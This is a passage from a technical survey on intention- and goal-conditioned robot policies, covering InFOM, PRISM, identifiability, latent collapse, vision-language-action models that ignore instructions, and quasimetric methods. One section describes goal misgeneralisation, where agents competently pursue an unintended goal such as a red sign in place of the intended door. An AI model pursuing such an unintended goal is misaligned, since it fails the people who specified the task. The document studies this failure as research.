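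| A method that guesses the missing actions | 46 and 75 | 33 and 35 |
| Intention-conditioned values | 66 and 75 | 32 and 35 |
| Actions and rewards for all the data | 75 and 75 | 42 and 41 |

Guessing the actions worked about as well in three of the four cases. But it failed completely in another test, where the videos showed agents with different bodies and only the intention-conditioned values led to good performance. These values also gave the best results in three of four Atari games, using about 90 minutes of YouTube video per game.

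To test whether intentions mattered, Ghosh and colleagues trained a version with only one intention, the average behaviour in the recordings. This version did worse in the large maze but not in the medium one. They suggest that long-range planning in complex environments is harder to learn without intentions.

### InFOM

*Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models*, or InFOM, infers a code from the recordings themselves. Zheng and colleagues train it first on a large dataset without rewards, then on a smaller one with rewards for a particular task.

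#### Inferring the intention

InFOM assumes that consecutive steps, (s,a) and (s′,a′), share one intention. Its encoder p_e(z|s′,a′) can therefore infer the intention z from the second step, and the model q(x|s,a,z) predicts a future state x from the first step and z. Encoding the next step instead of the current one helps to avoid overfitting.

Training should make the future states in the recordings likely, but the probability of x is an average over every possible code, which is too expensive to compute. InFOM therefore maximises an *evidence lower bound*:

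log q(x|s,a) ≥ E_{z∼p_e}[log q(x|s,a,z)] − λ KL(p_e(z|s′,a′) ‖ N(0,I)).

To derive the bound, one rewrites the average over all codes as an average over the encoder's codes, weighting each term by p(z)/p_e(z|s′,a′), where p(z) is the standard normal distribution N(0,I). The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so moving the logarithm inside the average gives the bound with λ = 1. A larger λ gives a lower but still valid bound. The KL term penalises information in the codes, as in Kobayashi and colleagues' metacontroller. This penalty was small in the experiments, where λ was between 0.005 and 0.2. Zheng and colleagues argue that such values are acceptable because rescaling the data has the same effect.

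#### Predicting future states

The model q has to represent several separate futures at once, so InFOM uses *flow matching*. A network v learns a direction for every point in the space of states. To generate a state, the program starts at a random point ε and follows these directions for ten short steps. During training, the program picks a point on the straight line from ε to a known state x and teaches v to output x − ε there.

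The future states come from the rule

p(x|s,a,z) = (1−γ) 1(x = s) + γ E[p(x|s′,a′,z)].

The loss trains v to generate the current state, with weight 1−γ, and to match what a slowly updated copy of v produces for the next step under the same code, with weight γ. Training this way would mix the futures of two intentions if a person changed their aim between the two steps, but it also lets the model join pieces of different recordings, as other forms of bootstrapping do.

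#### A soft maximum over intentions

In the second stage, InFOM learns to predict the task's reward r(x) from the state. The value of an action under intention z is then the average reward over N generated futures:

Q_z(s,a) = (1/((1−γ)N)) Σᵢ r(xᵢ), with N = 16.

*Generalised policy improvement* chooses the action with the highest Q_z(s,a) across all intentions. If the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as following any single intention throughout.

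InFOM has infinitely many codes, so it cannot compare them all. It learns one function Q(s,a) by minimising an *expectile loss*, in which the squared error has weight μ when Q is below Q_z and 1 − μ when it is above. At μ = 0.5 the result is the ordinary average, and as μ approaches 1 it approaches the maximum. Suppose there are two equally likely intentions:

| Action | Value under the first | Value under the second | Average | Expectile, μ = 0.9 | Maximum |
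|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 0 | 3 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Right | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Going right scores higher on the average, but going left scores higher on the expectile because some people in the recordings did very well from there. The final policy maximises Q, with a cloning term that keeps it close to the recorded actions.

#### Results

Zheng and colleagues compared InFOM with eight other methods on 36 tasks with exact state information and 4 with camera images. They report a median 1.8-fold improvement in returns and a 36% relative increase in success rate. Across the 20 state-based manipulation tasks, InFOM's average success rate was about 35%, compared with about 26% for the best other method.

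The gains were uneven. These are averages over the tasks in each group, next to the best other method for that group:

| Tasks | Measure | InFOM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Return, out of 1,000 | 177 | 259 |
| Two-legged walker | Return, out of 1,000 | 381 | 309 |
| Jaco robot arm | Return, out of 1,000 | 727 | 68 |
| One cube | Success, % | 78 | 88 |
| Two cubes | Success, % | 11 | 4 |
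| Drawer, window and cube | Success, % | 32 | 14 |
| 4×4 button puzzle | Success, % | 18 | 5 |

The Jaco arm receives a reward only near its target. One of the other methods did much better when Zheng and colleagues gave it a reward that increased steadily as the arm approached the target. Some of InFOM's advantage therefore seems to come from handling rare rewards.

To test the role of intentions, they removed the intention code from the model of future states. Without intentions to take a maximum over, this version improved on the average behaviour in the data instead. It did significantly worse than InFOM, but they tested it on only two tasks, a jumping quadruped and the first of the drawer-and-window tasks. In the same experiment, the soft maximum performed 44% better than an exact maximum over 32 random codes.

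In *Occupancy Modeling via Drifting*, Uhrich, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) later compared models with and without intentions in the four groups of simulated robots that include the cheetah and the Jaco arm. They also tried a different generator, which produces a future state in one step instead of ten. They conclude that conditioning on intentions "pays off, but is not strictly necessary", and point out that poor inference of the intention can cancel out its benefits.

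### Do the codes match real intentions?

InFOM could improve performance even if its codes had little to do with what anyone intended. In the second stage, it draws random codes from N(0,I) instead of inferring them from the recordings. Using inferred codes changed performance by about 7%, which was not significant. The codes have to cover a useful range of futures, but InFOM does not have to identify the intention behind a given recording.

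The main evidence that the codes match intentions is a set of plots. Zheng and colleagues took a run in which a robot arm picks up a blue block and places it elsewhere, inferred a code for each step, and compressed the codes to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. The codes for picking and placing formed clear clusters. With two earlier methods, which learn forward-backward and Hilbert representations, the codes for picking and placing were mixed together. InFOM also predicted future states more accurately than models built on those representations in both tasks where they were compared.

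But picking and placing differ in the arm's position and in whether the gripper is open, as well as in purpose. The encoder receives this information, so clusters would appear even if the code described only the robot's posture. The plots also compare two phases of one task, whereas the method is motivated by different users having different tasks. An encoder that receives a single step can't separate two users walking down the same corridor towards different rooms. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a pair of steps may not capture the intention behind a whole trajectory.

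Many of the tests used recordings that contained no user's intention to recover. The recordings for the 16 tasks with simulated robots came from exploration algorithms, which seek out new states instead of carrying out tasks. The most realistic dataset contained 73,499 episodes of a real robot picking up, placing and moving objects on command. After training on it, InFOM performed 34% better than the best of three other methods, but only on a single simulated task, picking up a can. The test measured performance on that task, not whether the inferred intentions matched the commands.

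A stronger test would compare the codes with labels, as Li and colleagues did for overtaking, but such labels are scarce. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) notes that robot datasets typically have none, and uses artificial navigation tasks so that the modes are known.

### Intentions that change

People also change their aims partway through a recording. Models that account for this usually belong to *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) assumes a small set of reward functions, one for each intention, and infers which was active at each step. The chance of switching depends only on the current intention, so the model cannot represent an animal that gives up because it has failed several times.

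Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, or PRISM, let the switch depend on everything that has happened so far. They describe the agent with a *hidden-intention Markov decision process*, which is an ordinary one with an unobserved intention zₜ at each step and a separate reward function for each intention. A recurrent network reads the history and gives each intention k a probability fₖ. Each reward function implies a policy πₖ, under which better actions are more likely. The probability that intention k was active when the agent took action a in state s is then

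wₖ = fₖ πₖ(a|s) / Σⱼ fⱼ πⱼ(a|s).

Suppose a mouse reaches a junction and the network assigns probability 0.7 to "water" and 0.3 to "home". The mouse then takes a turn that has probability 0.1 under "water" and 0.8 under "home". Multiplying the two probabilities for each intention gives 0.07 for "water" and 0.24 for "home", so the probability that the mouse is heading home rises to 0.24 / (0.07 + 0.24), or about 0.77. PRISM uses an *expectation-maximisation* algorithm, which alternates between computing these probabilities for every recorded step and using them as weights to refit the network and the reward functions.

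Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated agent whose intentions they knew. The agent headed for one corner of a 5×5 grid, and each barrier it met made it more likely to give up and go to the opposite corner. PRISM predicted held-out behaviour better than the earlier methods. It also recovered the values for giving up more accurately than the model without memory, with an average error of 5.60 compared with 6.12. But for the original goal, a method with only one intention had the smallest error, 2.06 compared with PRISM's 2.40.

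The main test used recordings of ten thirsty mice exploring a dark, 127-position labyrinth for seven hours. Water was available in one place, at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM learned one reward map that led to the water, one that led to the entrance and one with no clear destination, which the researchers call exploring. Switches between intentions coincided with visits to the water and the entrance. This is better evidence than a cluster plot because a visit to the water is an independent event that is obviously connected to the aim. It doesn't show what the mouse wanted at each step between those visits.

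Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely. They first grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, the segments looked like approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. The researchers chose these names after looking at the results.

They also had to choose the number of intentions, and the data did not settle it. A higher log-likelihood means better predictions of held-out behaviour:

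| Number of intentions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Robot arm | −2.52 | −1.81 | −1.43 | −1.17 | −0.97 | −0.82 |

Sheng and colleagues' predictions kept improving as the number of intentions rose, up to the largest number they tried. They used three for the mice, partly because the gains were shrinking and partly to match an earlier study, and four for the robot because with five or more the segments became too short to name. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead infers the number from the demonstrations, and found that underestimating or overestimating it does harm.

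### Different intentions, same recordings

Better prediction cannot settle the matter if several sets of intentions predict the same data. A model is *identifiable* if only one setting of its parameters fits the distribution of the data, apart from a reordering of the labels. Suppose people turn left at a junction half the time. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Left turns overall | Same person turns the same way on two visits |
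|---|---|---|
| Half the people always want left, half always want right | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Two thirds go left 75% of the time, one third always go right | 50% | 75% |
| Half go left 85% of the time, half go left 15% of the time | 50% | 75% |

Single, unlinked decisions cannot separate these, however many are recorded. Two visits by each person, with aims unchanged between them, rule some out but leave the last two tied (the percentages in the bottom row are rounded). A third visit would separate those two. Long recordings therefore help, provided the model uses the information about which decisions belong to the same person. Hausman and colleagues trained on shuffled pairs of states and actions, which discards that information.

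One of their experiments shows how a code can represent a distinction that nobody intended. Their demonstrations reached a single target in one consistent way. After they thinned out the data and trained a policy with two codes, the arm learned two different paths to the target. The extra term rewards codes for producing different behaviour, whether or not the demonstrators had different aims.

Inferring rewards adds a further ambiguity, even when the behaviour reflects only one intention. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so that reward is consistent with any behaviour. To arrive at a single reward, methods such as PRISM need extra assumptions about how people choose their actions.

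Some theoretical work, mostly on the similar problem of recovering hidden actions from video, shows what additional information would help. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) is, to its authors' knowledge, the first study of identifiability in that setting. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves that recordings from one demonstrator are in general not enough, because different combinations of actions and effects can produce the same sequence of observations. If the data include many demonstrators and label who made each recording, the hidden actions become identifiable under certain conditions, because demonstrators choose actions at different rates while the effects of those actions stay the same. A small amount of data with labelled actions is then enough to match the learned actions to the real ones.

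## When does a policy ignore or mistake its goal?

A policy learns to use its goal only where the goal adds information about the action beyond what the state already reveals. This information, I(A;G|S), cannot exceed either of two entropies:

I(A;G|S) ≤ H(G|S) and I(A;G|S) ≤ H(A|S).

A policy can ignore its goal if the state already reveals it, so that H(G|S) is zero. For example, a robot that sees a drawer only when its task is to open the drawer does not need the instruction. The policy can also ignore the goal if only one action is possible, as in a corridor with one way forward, where H(A|S) is zero. Even when the goal and the action both vary, they may be almost unrelated, and this is more likely when the goal is further away.

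### Training on distant goals

Hindsight relabelling requires choosing how far ahead in the trajectory to look for the replacement goal. Zhou and colleagues argue that looking too far ahead makes a policy worse even at reaching nearby goals. Ordinary tests can't show this because distant goals are also harder to reach.

They separated the two effects with an *oracle planner*, a program that knows the best route and gives the policy a series of nearby subgoals. Every policy then faced the same task in the same short steps, and only the distance of its training goals differed. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, cloned policies became much worse at reaching nearby subgoals as the training goals became more distant. Policies trained by reinforcement learning were affected less, and how much less depended on the training objective and the type of policy.

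Zhou and colleagues conclude that performance depends on how much the goal reveals about the action. Distance alone does not explain the results, because policies could still do well when their training included some distant goals among many nearby ones. Replacing some of the goals with unrelated states from the dataset made every method worse.

Suppose a robot has to put three blocks in fixed places, and the recordings contain all six possible orders equally often. The first action is to reach for one of the blocks:

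| State used as the training goal | What it reveals about the first block | Information |
|---|---|---|
| After one block is in place | Which one it was | 1.58 bits |
| After two blocks are in place | That it was one of those two | 0.58 bits |
| After all three are in place | Nothing | 0 bits |

All six orders end in the same state, so one cannot tell from the final state how the robot began. Similarly, a trajectory with a corrected mistake can end in the same place as one without. Zhou and colleagues prove that the information a future state carries about the first action can never increase with distance, because once the state k steps ahead is known, a later state adds nothing about that action.

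This proof assumes that the recorded agent chose each action from the current state alone. The assumption fails when a person keeps to one intention for many steps. Two people may approach the same doorway differently because they are heading for different rooms beyond it, so the later state contains information about the earlier steps.

A second result shows how reinforcement learning can compensate. Let π* be the policy that training aims for, and let β(a|s) be the recorded behaviour averaged over all goals. Then

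E[D(π*,β)²] ≤ E[Δ(s,g)²]/(8α²) + I(A;G|S),

where D is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies can give to any set of actions. Δ is the gap in Q-value between the best and worst recorded actions, and α sets how closely the policy must stay to the recordings. If both terms on the right are small, the policy must be close to one that ignores the goal. Cloning has no Q-values, so it has only the second term.

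The first term also shrinks as the goal gets farther away. With γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 on arrival, a mistake that adds two steps reduces the discounted return by 0.018 when the goal is 10 steps away, but by only 0.0027 when it is 200 steps away.

Ignoring a distant goal may do no harm in itself, since a robot that has to place all three blocks can start with any of them. The harm comes from using one network for goals at all distances. Zhou and colleagues measured how much the policy's action changed after a small change in the goal, compared with a small change in the state. As the training goals became more distant, the goal's share of this sensitivity fell, even for nearby goals. The measure covers only small changes around particular inputs, so it does not estimate the mutual information.

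### Restoring sensitivity to the goal

To test whether this shift in sensitivity causes the poor performance, Zhou and colleagues tried to reverse it. They started from an existing method that trains one policy on nearby subgoals only, then uses it to teach a second policy that receives the final goal. Ordinarily the second policy copies the first one's actions. In their version, *Sobolev bootstrapping*, it also copies how those actions respond to changes in the state, by minimising

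‖∂π(s,g)/∂s − ∂π_near(s,s_g)/∂s‖²,

where s_g is a subgoal on the way to g. The two policies receive different goals, so the method does not compare their responses to the goal. Even so, sensitivity to the goal rose. Success rates rose in 13 of 16 environments, of which these are a selection, in percent:

| Task | Existing method | With Sobolev bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Point, large maze | 85 | 83 |
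| Ant, giant maze | 73 | 87 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 46 | 57 |
| Arm, two cubes | 40 | 57 |
| Arm, three cubes | 4 | 30 |
| Arm, four cubes | 0 | 3 |
| Arm, 3×3 button puzzle | 9 | 15 |
| Arm, 4×4 button puzzle | 26 | 41 |

The clearest gain came in a simpler test, where the arm had to move only one of three cubes on the table and the success rate rose from 18% to 74%. Penalising all sensitivity to the state raised it no higher than 24%, so the benefit depends on the policy learning which parts of the state matter at each moment, not just on making it smoother. The method increased training time by about 60% in the four-cube task and almost fourfold in the giant humanoid maze.

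### Codes that the decoder can do without

A learned code can go unused for a similar reason. The variational models in the previous section pair their encoder with a *decoder*, which predicts the behaviour from the code z. In *latent collapse*, the encoder gives the same distribution of codes for every recording, and the decoder's output no longer depends on z. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) gives the two usual explanations, which are that the KL term in the training objective penalises information in the code and that a powerful decoder can fit the data without the code.

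Take the drivers who overtake on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Suppose the side is not visible from the car's position for the first three steps. The cost below is the number of bits needed to predict the manoeuvre, plus the charge for information in the code:

| Decoder | Cost without a code | Cost with a code for the side |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the current position | 3 bits | 1 bit |
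| Also remembers its earlier steps | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A decoder without a memory has to predict the side three times, so the code saves more than the 1 bit it uses. The code saves nothing overall when the decoder has a memory, because the decoder then predicts the side only once and stays on it. If the encoder is at all imprecise, using the code with this decoder increases the total number of bits.

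Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, proved the general version of this. The evidence lower bound can be rewritten as

log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)),

where q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution and p(z|x) is the exact one. A decoder that ignores z makes the second term zero, because the exact distribution is then just the prior, which the encoder can easily match. If the decoder can also represent the data perfectly on its own, nothing can beat this solution. Collapse can therefore be the best solution to the training problem as well as a failure to find a better one.

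The first clear reports came from language modelling. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) trained a model with one code per sentence and found that the KL term fell to zero in almost every run. To make the model use its code, they raised the weight of the KL term gradually from zero and hid some of the preceding words from the decoder. This worked, but the model's negative log-likelihood on test sentences was 101, slightly worse than the 100 of an ordinary language model. When the decoder could see none of the preceding words, the code reduced the negative log-likelihood from 135 to 125.

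Chen and colleagues proposed limiting the decoder so that it cannot represent whatever the code is supposed to carry. For images, a decoder that has access to only a small patch around each pixel can model texture but needs the code for the overall shape. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (2019) leaves the decoder unrestricted and instead restricts the encoder to distributions that cannot match the prior.

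These experiments used text and images, so they do not show how often policies collapse. But the same conditions can arise in a policy. A network that receives a long history of states and actions resembles the decoder with a memory, and a flow-based generator like InFOM's can represent several separate futures without a code. InFOM uses a small λ, which penalises information in the code only lightly and should reduce the risk of collapse.

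### Robots that act on the scene alone

*Vision-language-action models* are robot policies built on networks pretrained on images and text. They take a camera view and an instruction as input, but their training data often make the instruction redundant. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people usually collect robot data by repeating one task in one scene, so the scene predicts the instruction and H(G|S) is close to zero.

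They tested this by training the same model with and without instructions on two simulated benchmarks, RoboCasa and LIBERO. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Test | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

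In LIBERO Goal, several tasks, such as putting a bowl on the stove or in the drawer, share the same arrangement of objects. The model needed its instructions only on this test, so a high score on the other tests is almost no evidence that a robot follows instructions.

This experiment shows that a model can manage without instructions, but a model trained with them might still use them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested that by giving models trained on LIBERO new instructions in familiar scenes. All 50 new tasks were feasible, for example picking up an object that had previously been in the background. They counted how often each model completed the new task and how often it completed the old one instead:

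| Model | New task, % | Old task, % |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

To check whether the models were simply unable to do the new tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from some of the scenes. With the same instructions, the average success rate rose from 20% to 40%. The object had therefore caused some of the failures, although most attempts still failed without it.

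Their remedy computes two actions at each step, one with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

At ω = 1 this gives the ordinary action, and larger values give the instruction more influence. When a separately trained vision-only model supplied a_without, π0.5 completed the new task 21.7% of the time and the old one 36.2%. This is an improvement, but the robot still did the old task more often than the new one. Lian and colleagues instead add a training reward for actions that make the instruction easier to infer. This raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% on a benchmark whose scenes look different from the training data.

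Models differ greatly in how often they succeed without an instruction. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave several models an empty instruction on LIBERO Object, where the scene reveals the task. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96% of the time, π0.5 31.6% and SmolVLA never. Failing this test doesn't prove that a model understands instructions, because the model may fail only because an empty instruction is unfamiliar. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

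The instruction does reach the network's late layers, where a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the activations with over 99% accuracy. As with Kobayashi and colleagues' probes, this does not show that the policy uses the information. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), for example, a model made nearly the same movements when given a string of random letters as when given the real instruction. It also reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there.

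Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that instructions do influence the actions that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 predict. They changed the instructions for 10,000 recorded steps and measured how the predictions changed. Both models' predictions changed a lot when the instruction was empty, and especially when "left" became "right". They changed much less when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene. The test compared predictions with recordings and did not run the robot, so it can't show whether the changed actions were correct.

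Fine-tuning can also weaken a policy's existing ability to follow language instructions. *Breaking Lock-In* (2026) finds that policies fine-tuned on a small dataset can become tied to the objects or positions in its demonstrations. The paper's method limits how far the visual part of the network can move from its pretrained weights, and contrasts the old and new instructions while the robot runs. This improved responses to new instructions in simulation and on real robots, but the user must specify both instructions in advance.

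### Pursuing the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal outside the training conditions. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for reaching the east door, which always has a red sign during training. Going east and going to the red sign both earn full reward, so the robot could learn either. If someone then moves the sign, the robot may walk straight to the wrong door. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. described this kind of failure in the early 2020s and showed that a correct reward in training was not enough to ensure the intended goal elsewhere.

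In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training history predicts which goal it will pursue. They trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated 8×8 mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout training, and others had a second goal in a later stage. They then tested each of the 108 agents in the main analysis in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes the agent had never seen. For each pair, they recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 runs.

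Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, so the choices could have been erratic. To test this, they gave each object a score, under the assumption that

P(A rather than B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's object pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Most of an agent's choices therefore fit a single ranking of objects.

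Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But this depended on the shape, since an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black had the least influence, probably because the maze walls were also black.

Early goals also persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature and taught the agent less about the new feature.

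#### Predicting the preferences

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young developed *latent policy gradients*, a model with ten adjustable values, one for each colour and shape. In its simplest form, an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Each stage of training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level and divides the increase among its features. Suppose the level is 2 and the features share the increase equally:

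| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross already has a value of 1 because it is red. The agent has to learn only the remaining 1, so "cross" gains half as much value as it would in a new agent. The value of "diamond" never falls, so this simplified agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though crosses were its most recent goal.

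The full model replaces the equal shares with a matrix S, fitted to the agents' behaviour. The value of an object with features φ is φ·Sw, where w holds the ten adjustable values. Training moves w in the direction Sᵀφ, so features with larger entries in SSᵀ gain value faster. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black. The matrix also lets training on one feature change the value of another.

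Brown and Young fitted the model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting second object. Its average prediction error, measured as a KL divergence, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, so earlier goals matter. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, at 0.153. The model also predicted the behaviour of two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents.

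All the agents used the same learning algorithm and the same type of image-processing network, which is known to favour shape over colour. Each agent was trained only once. Other policies may therefore not favour shape.

#### What this implies for policies with a goal input

These agents saw only a picture of the maze, and only the reward specified their goal. When two unfamiliar objects appeared, the agents had no information about which one the designers wanted. A conditioned policy would receive that information, so the results do not transfer to it directly.

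But a goal input helps only if the policy has learned what it means. If every cross in training is red, the policy could learn to treat "find the cross" as "find something red" and so pursue the wrong goal. If each maze contains only one object, the instruction adds no information to the image, and the policy may learn to ignore it. Its choice would then depend, as with Brown and Young's agents, on its training history and on which features its network learns most easily. The behaviour of the robots that returned to their old tasks is consistent with this, although Brown and Young did not test conditioned policies. To avoid both problems, training would have to include scenes with several objects, make each object the goal in some episodes, and vary the combinations of colour and shape.

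## Does conditioning help with goals and tasks not met in training?

A user can give a conditioned policy any goal, including one not seen in training. Whether the policy succeeds depends on what is new about the goal. Researchers have mostly studied four kinds of change separately: longer distances, new pairings of start and goal, new rewards, and changed surroundings.

### More distant goals

Short trips are easier to learn than long ones, so it would be convenient if mastering them were enough. Myers and colleagues prove that it is, under certain conditions. Their proof uses a *quasimetric*, a measure of distance d that is never negative, is zero from a state to itself, and satisfies the triangle inequality

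d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g)

for every waypoint w. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can differ by direction, as with climbing onto a ledge and jumping off it. The number of steps on the quickest route is a quasimetric, because going through w can never be quicker than the quickest route.

Let d(s,a,g) be the distance to g if the agent takes action a first, and let the policy always pick the action that makes this smallest. Suppose w lies on a quickest route to g. If a is a best action for reaching w, then

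d(s,a,g) ≤ d(s,a,w) + d(w,g) = d(s,w) + d(w,g) = d(s,g),

so a is also a best action for reaching g. The policy can therefore act the same way whether it receives the final goal or a waypoint on the way there. Myers and colleagues call this *planning invariance*, since a planner that supplied waypoints would not improve such a policy.

Planning invariance lets a policy that succeeds on short trips succeed on long ones too. Suppose a robot acts optimally for every goal up to 4 steps away and then receives a goal 8 steps away. Some waypoint on the quickest route is 4 steps away. Because the policy is planning invariant, the robot takes the same step towards the goal as it would towards that waypoint, and that step is optimal. It is now 7 steps from the goal, and the same argument applies. The policy is therefore optimal for goals up to 8 steps away, and repeating the reasoning extends this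 to 16 steps, then 32, and eventually to every pair of states.

The proof assumes that the robot has mastered short trips everywhere. If it cannot get through one doorway, every long route through that doorway fails too. The proof also concerns exact distances. In a learned quasimetric, the triangle inequality stops long distances from being too large, but not from being too small, so a network could still underestimate the distance between the two sides of a wall.

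Real policies lose something each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues write η for the share of the success rate that remains. If a policy always succeeds at some short distance, constant values of η would give these success rates further away:

| η | 2 times as far | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |

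They also define a policy's *reach* as its success rate added up over all distances. The reach is infinite if η is at least 0.5, because each doubling adds twice as much new distance as the one before and at most halves the success rate. But a policy with infinite reach can still have a success rate of only 6% at 16 times the distance.

In a simple navigation task, Myers and colleagues trained several versions of contrastive reinforcement learning on short trips. η was about 0.5 with the ordinary straight-line distance between vectors and about 0.8 with a network built to satisfy the triangle inequality. The version with this network was also the closest to planning invariance. A random policy was perfectly invariant because it ignored both waypoints and goals, but it did badly even at nearby goals.

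The researchers then trained a simulated ant on goals at most 10 metres away. Both the algorithm and the type of network affected how well the ant reached more distant goals, and every method succeeded less often at those than at nearer ones. The quasimetric network also kept a larger share of its success than a standard network did in a winding ant maze and with a humanoid.

These results are compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that training on distant goals can weaken a policy's use of nearby ones. The theorem assumes a policy already optimal for nearby goals, and training on too many distant goals can prevent a policy from becoming optimal for nearby ones.

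A suitable goal input can have much the same effect as a quasimetric. Swaminathan and colleagues give their policy a direction instead of a goal, and prove that the directions to a waypoint and to the final goal differ by at most

(8√(2Lδ) + 2√(2Lε)) / m.

Here δ is the largest error in the learned distances, ε is the length of the detour through the waypoint, L describes how sharply the distances curve, and m describes how steeply they slope. Because of the square roots, cutting both δ and ε to a quarter only halves the bound. The result also assumes smooth motion without drift.

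#### Learning distances from several steps at once

In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) built a method called MQE around a quasimetric network. The value of state s for goal g is V(g)e^(−d(s,g)), so it falls as the distance from s to g grows. For a recorded step (s,a) and a waypoint w reached k steps later, training moves e^(−d((s,a),g)) towards γᵏe^(−d(w,g)). If actions have predictable results, this makes the distance to g from (s,a) equal to the distance from w plus a fixed amount for each of the k steps.

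The waypoint is sometimes the next state and usually a later one. On a humanoid maze, this mixture gave a success rate of 26.5%, compared with 0% when using only the next state and 1.7% when always using the state 50 steps ahead. Long jumps pass information back quickly, while single steps keep neighbouring distances consistent.

Zheng and colleagues also added a "colossal" ant maze to OGBench, which can take 4,000 steps to cross. These are success rates in percent, with the best of seven other methods for each task:

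| Task | MQE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, short recordings | 59 | 50 |
| Ant, giant maze, short recordings | 35 | 9 |
| Ant, colossal maze, short recordings | 28 | 0.5 |
| Ant, colossal maze, long recordings | 49 | 23 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short recordings | 27 | 6 |
| Arm, two cubes | 41 | 40 |
| Arm, 4×4 button puzzle | 19 | 26 |
| Arm, 4×4 button puzzle, camera images | 18 | 60 |

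The short ant recordings covered only about 4 metres each, so the colossal maze required trips roughly ten times as long. MQE did best in all the mazes, but HIQL, the two-level method, was far ahead on the puzzle with camera images. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) cautions that MQE makes stronger assumptions about the structure of values than ordinary bootstrapping does, and can perform worse where those assumptions are wrong.

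### Starts and goals that never appeared together

Suppose some recordings go from A to B and others from B to C, but none go from A to C. Q-learning can join them. From the second group, the network learns the value of B when the goal is C. If training also pairs the steps from A to B with the goal C, bootstrapping passes that value back to A. Goal-conditioned cloning cannot join them this way, because it takes each goal from later in the same recording. It trains on A with goal B and on B with goal C, but never on A with goal C, so the network must extrapolate to that pair.

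More data would not fix this. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, imagine recordings made by several policies β_h, one for each hidden context h, such as a user or an instruction. Averaging them gives a single policy,

β(a|s) = Σ_h β_h(a|s) p(h|s),

which visits the same states overall. But β can follow one recorder as far as B and another from there to C, so it connects pairs that no single recording contains. Those pairs are missing from the training data even if the number of recordings is infinite.

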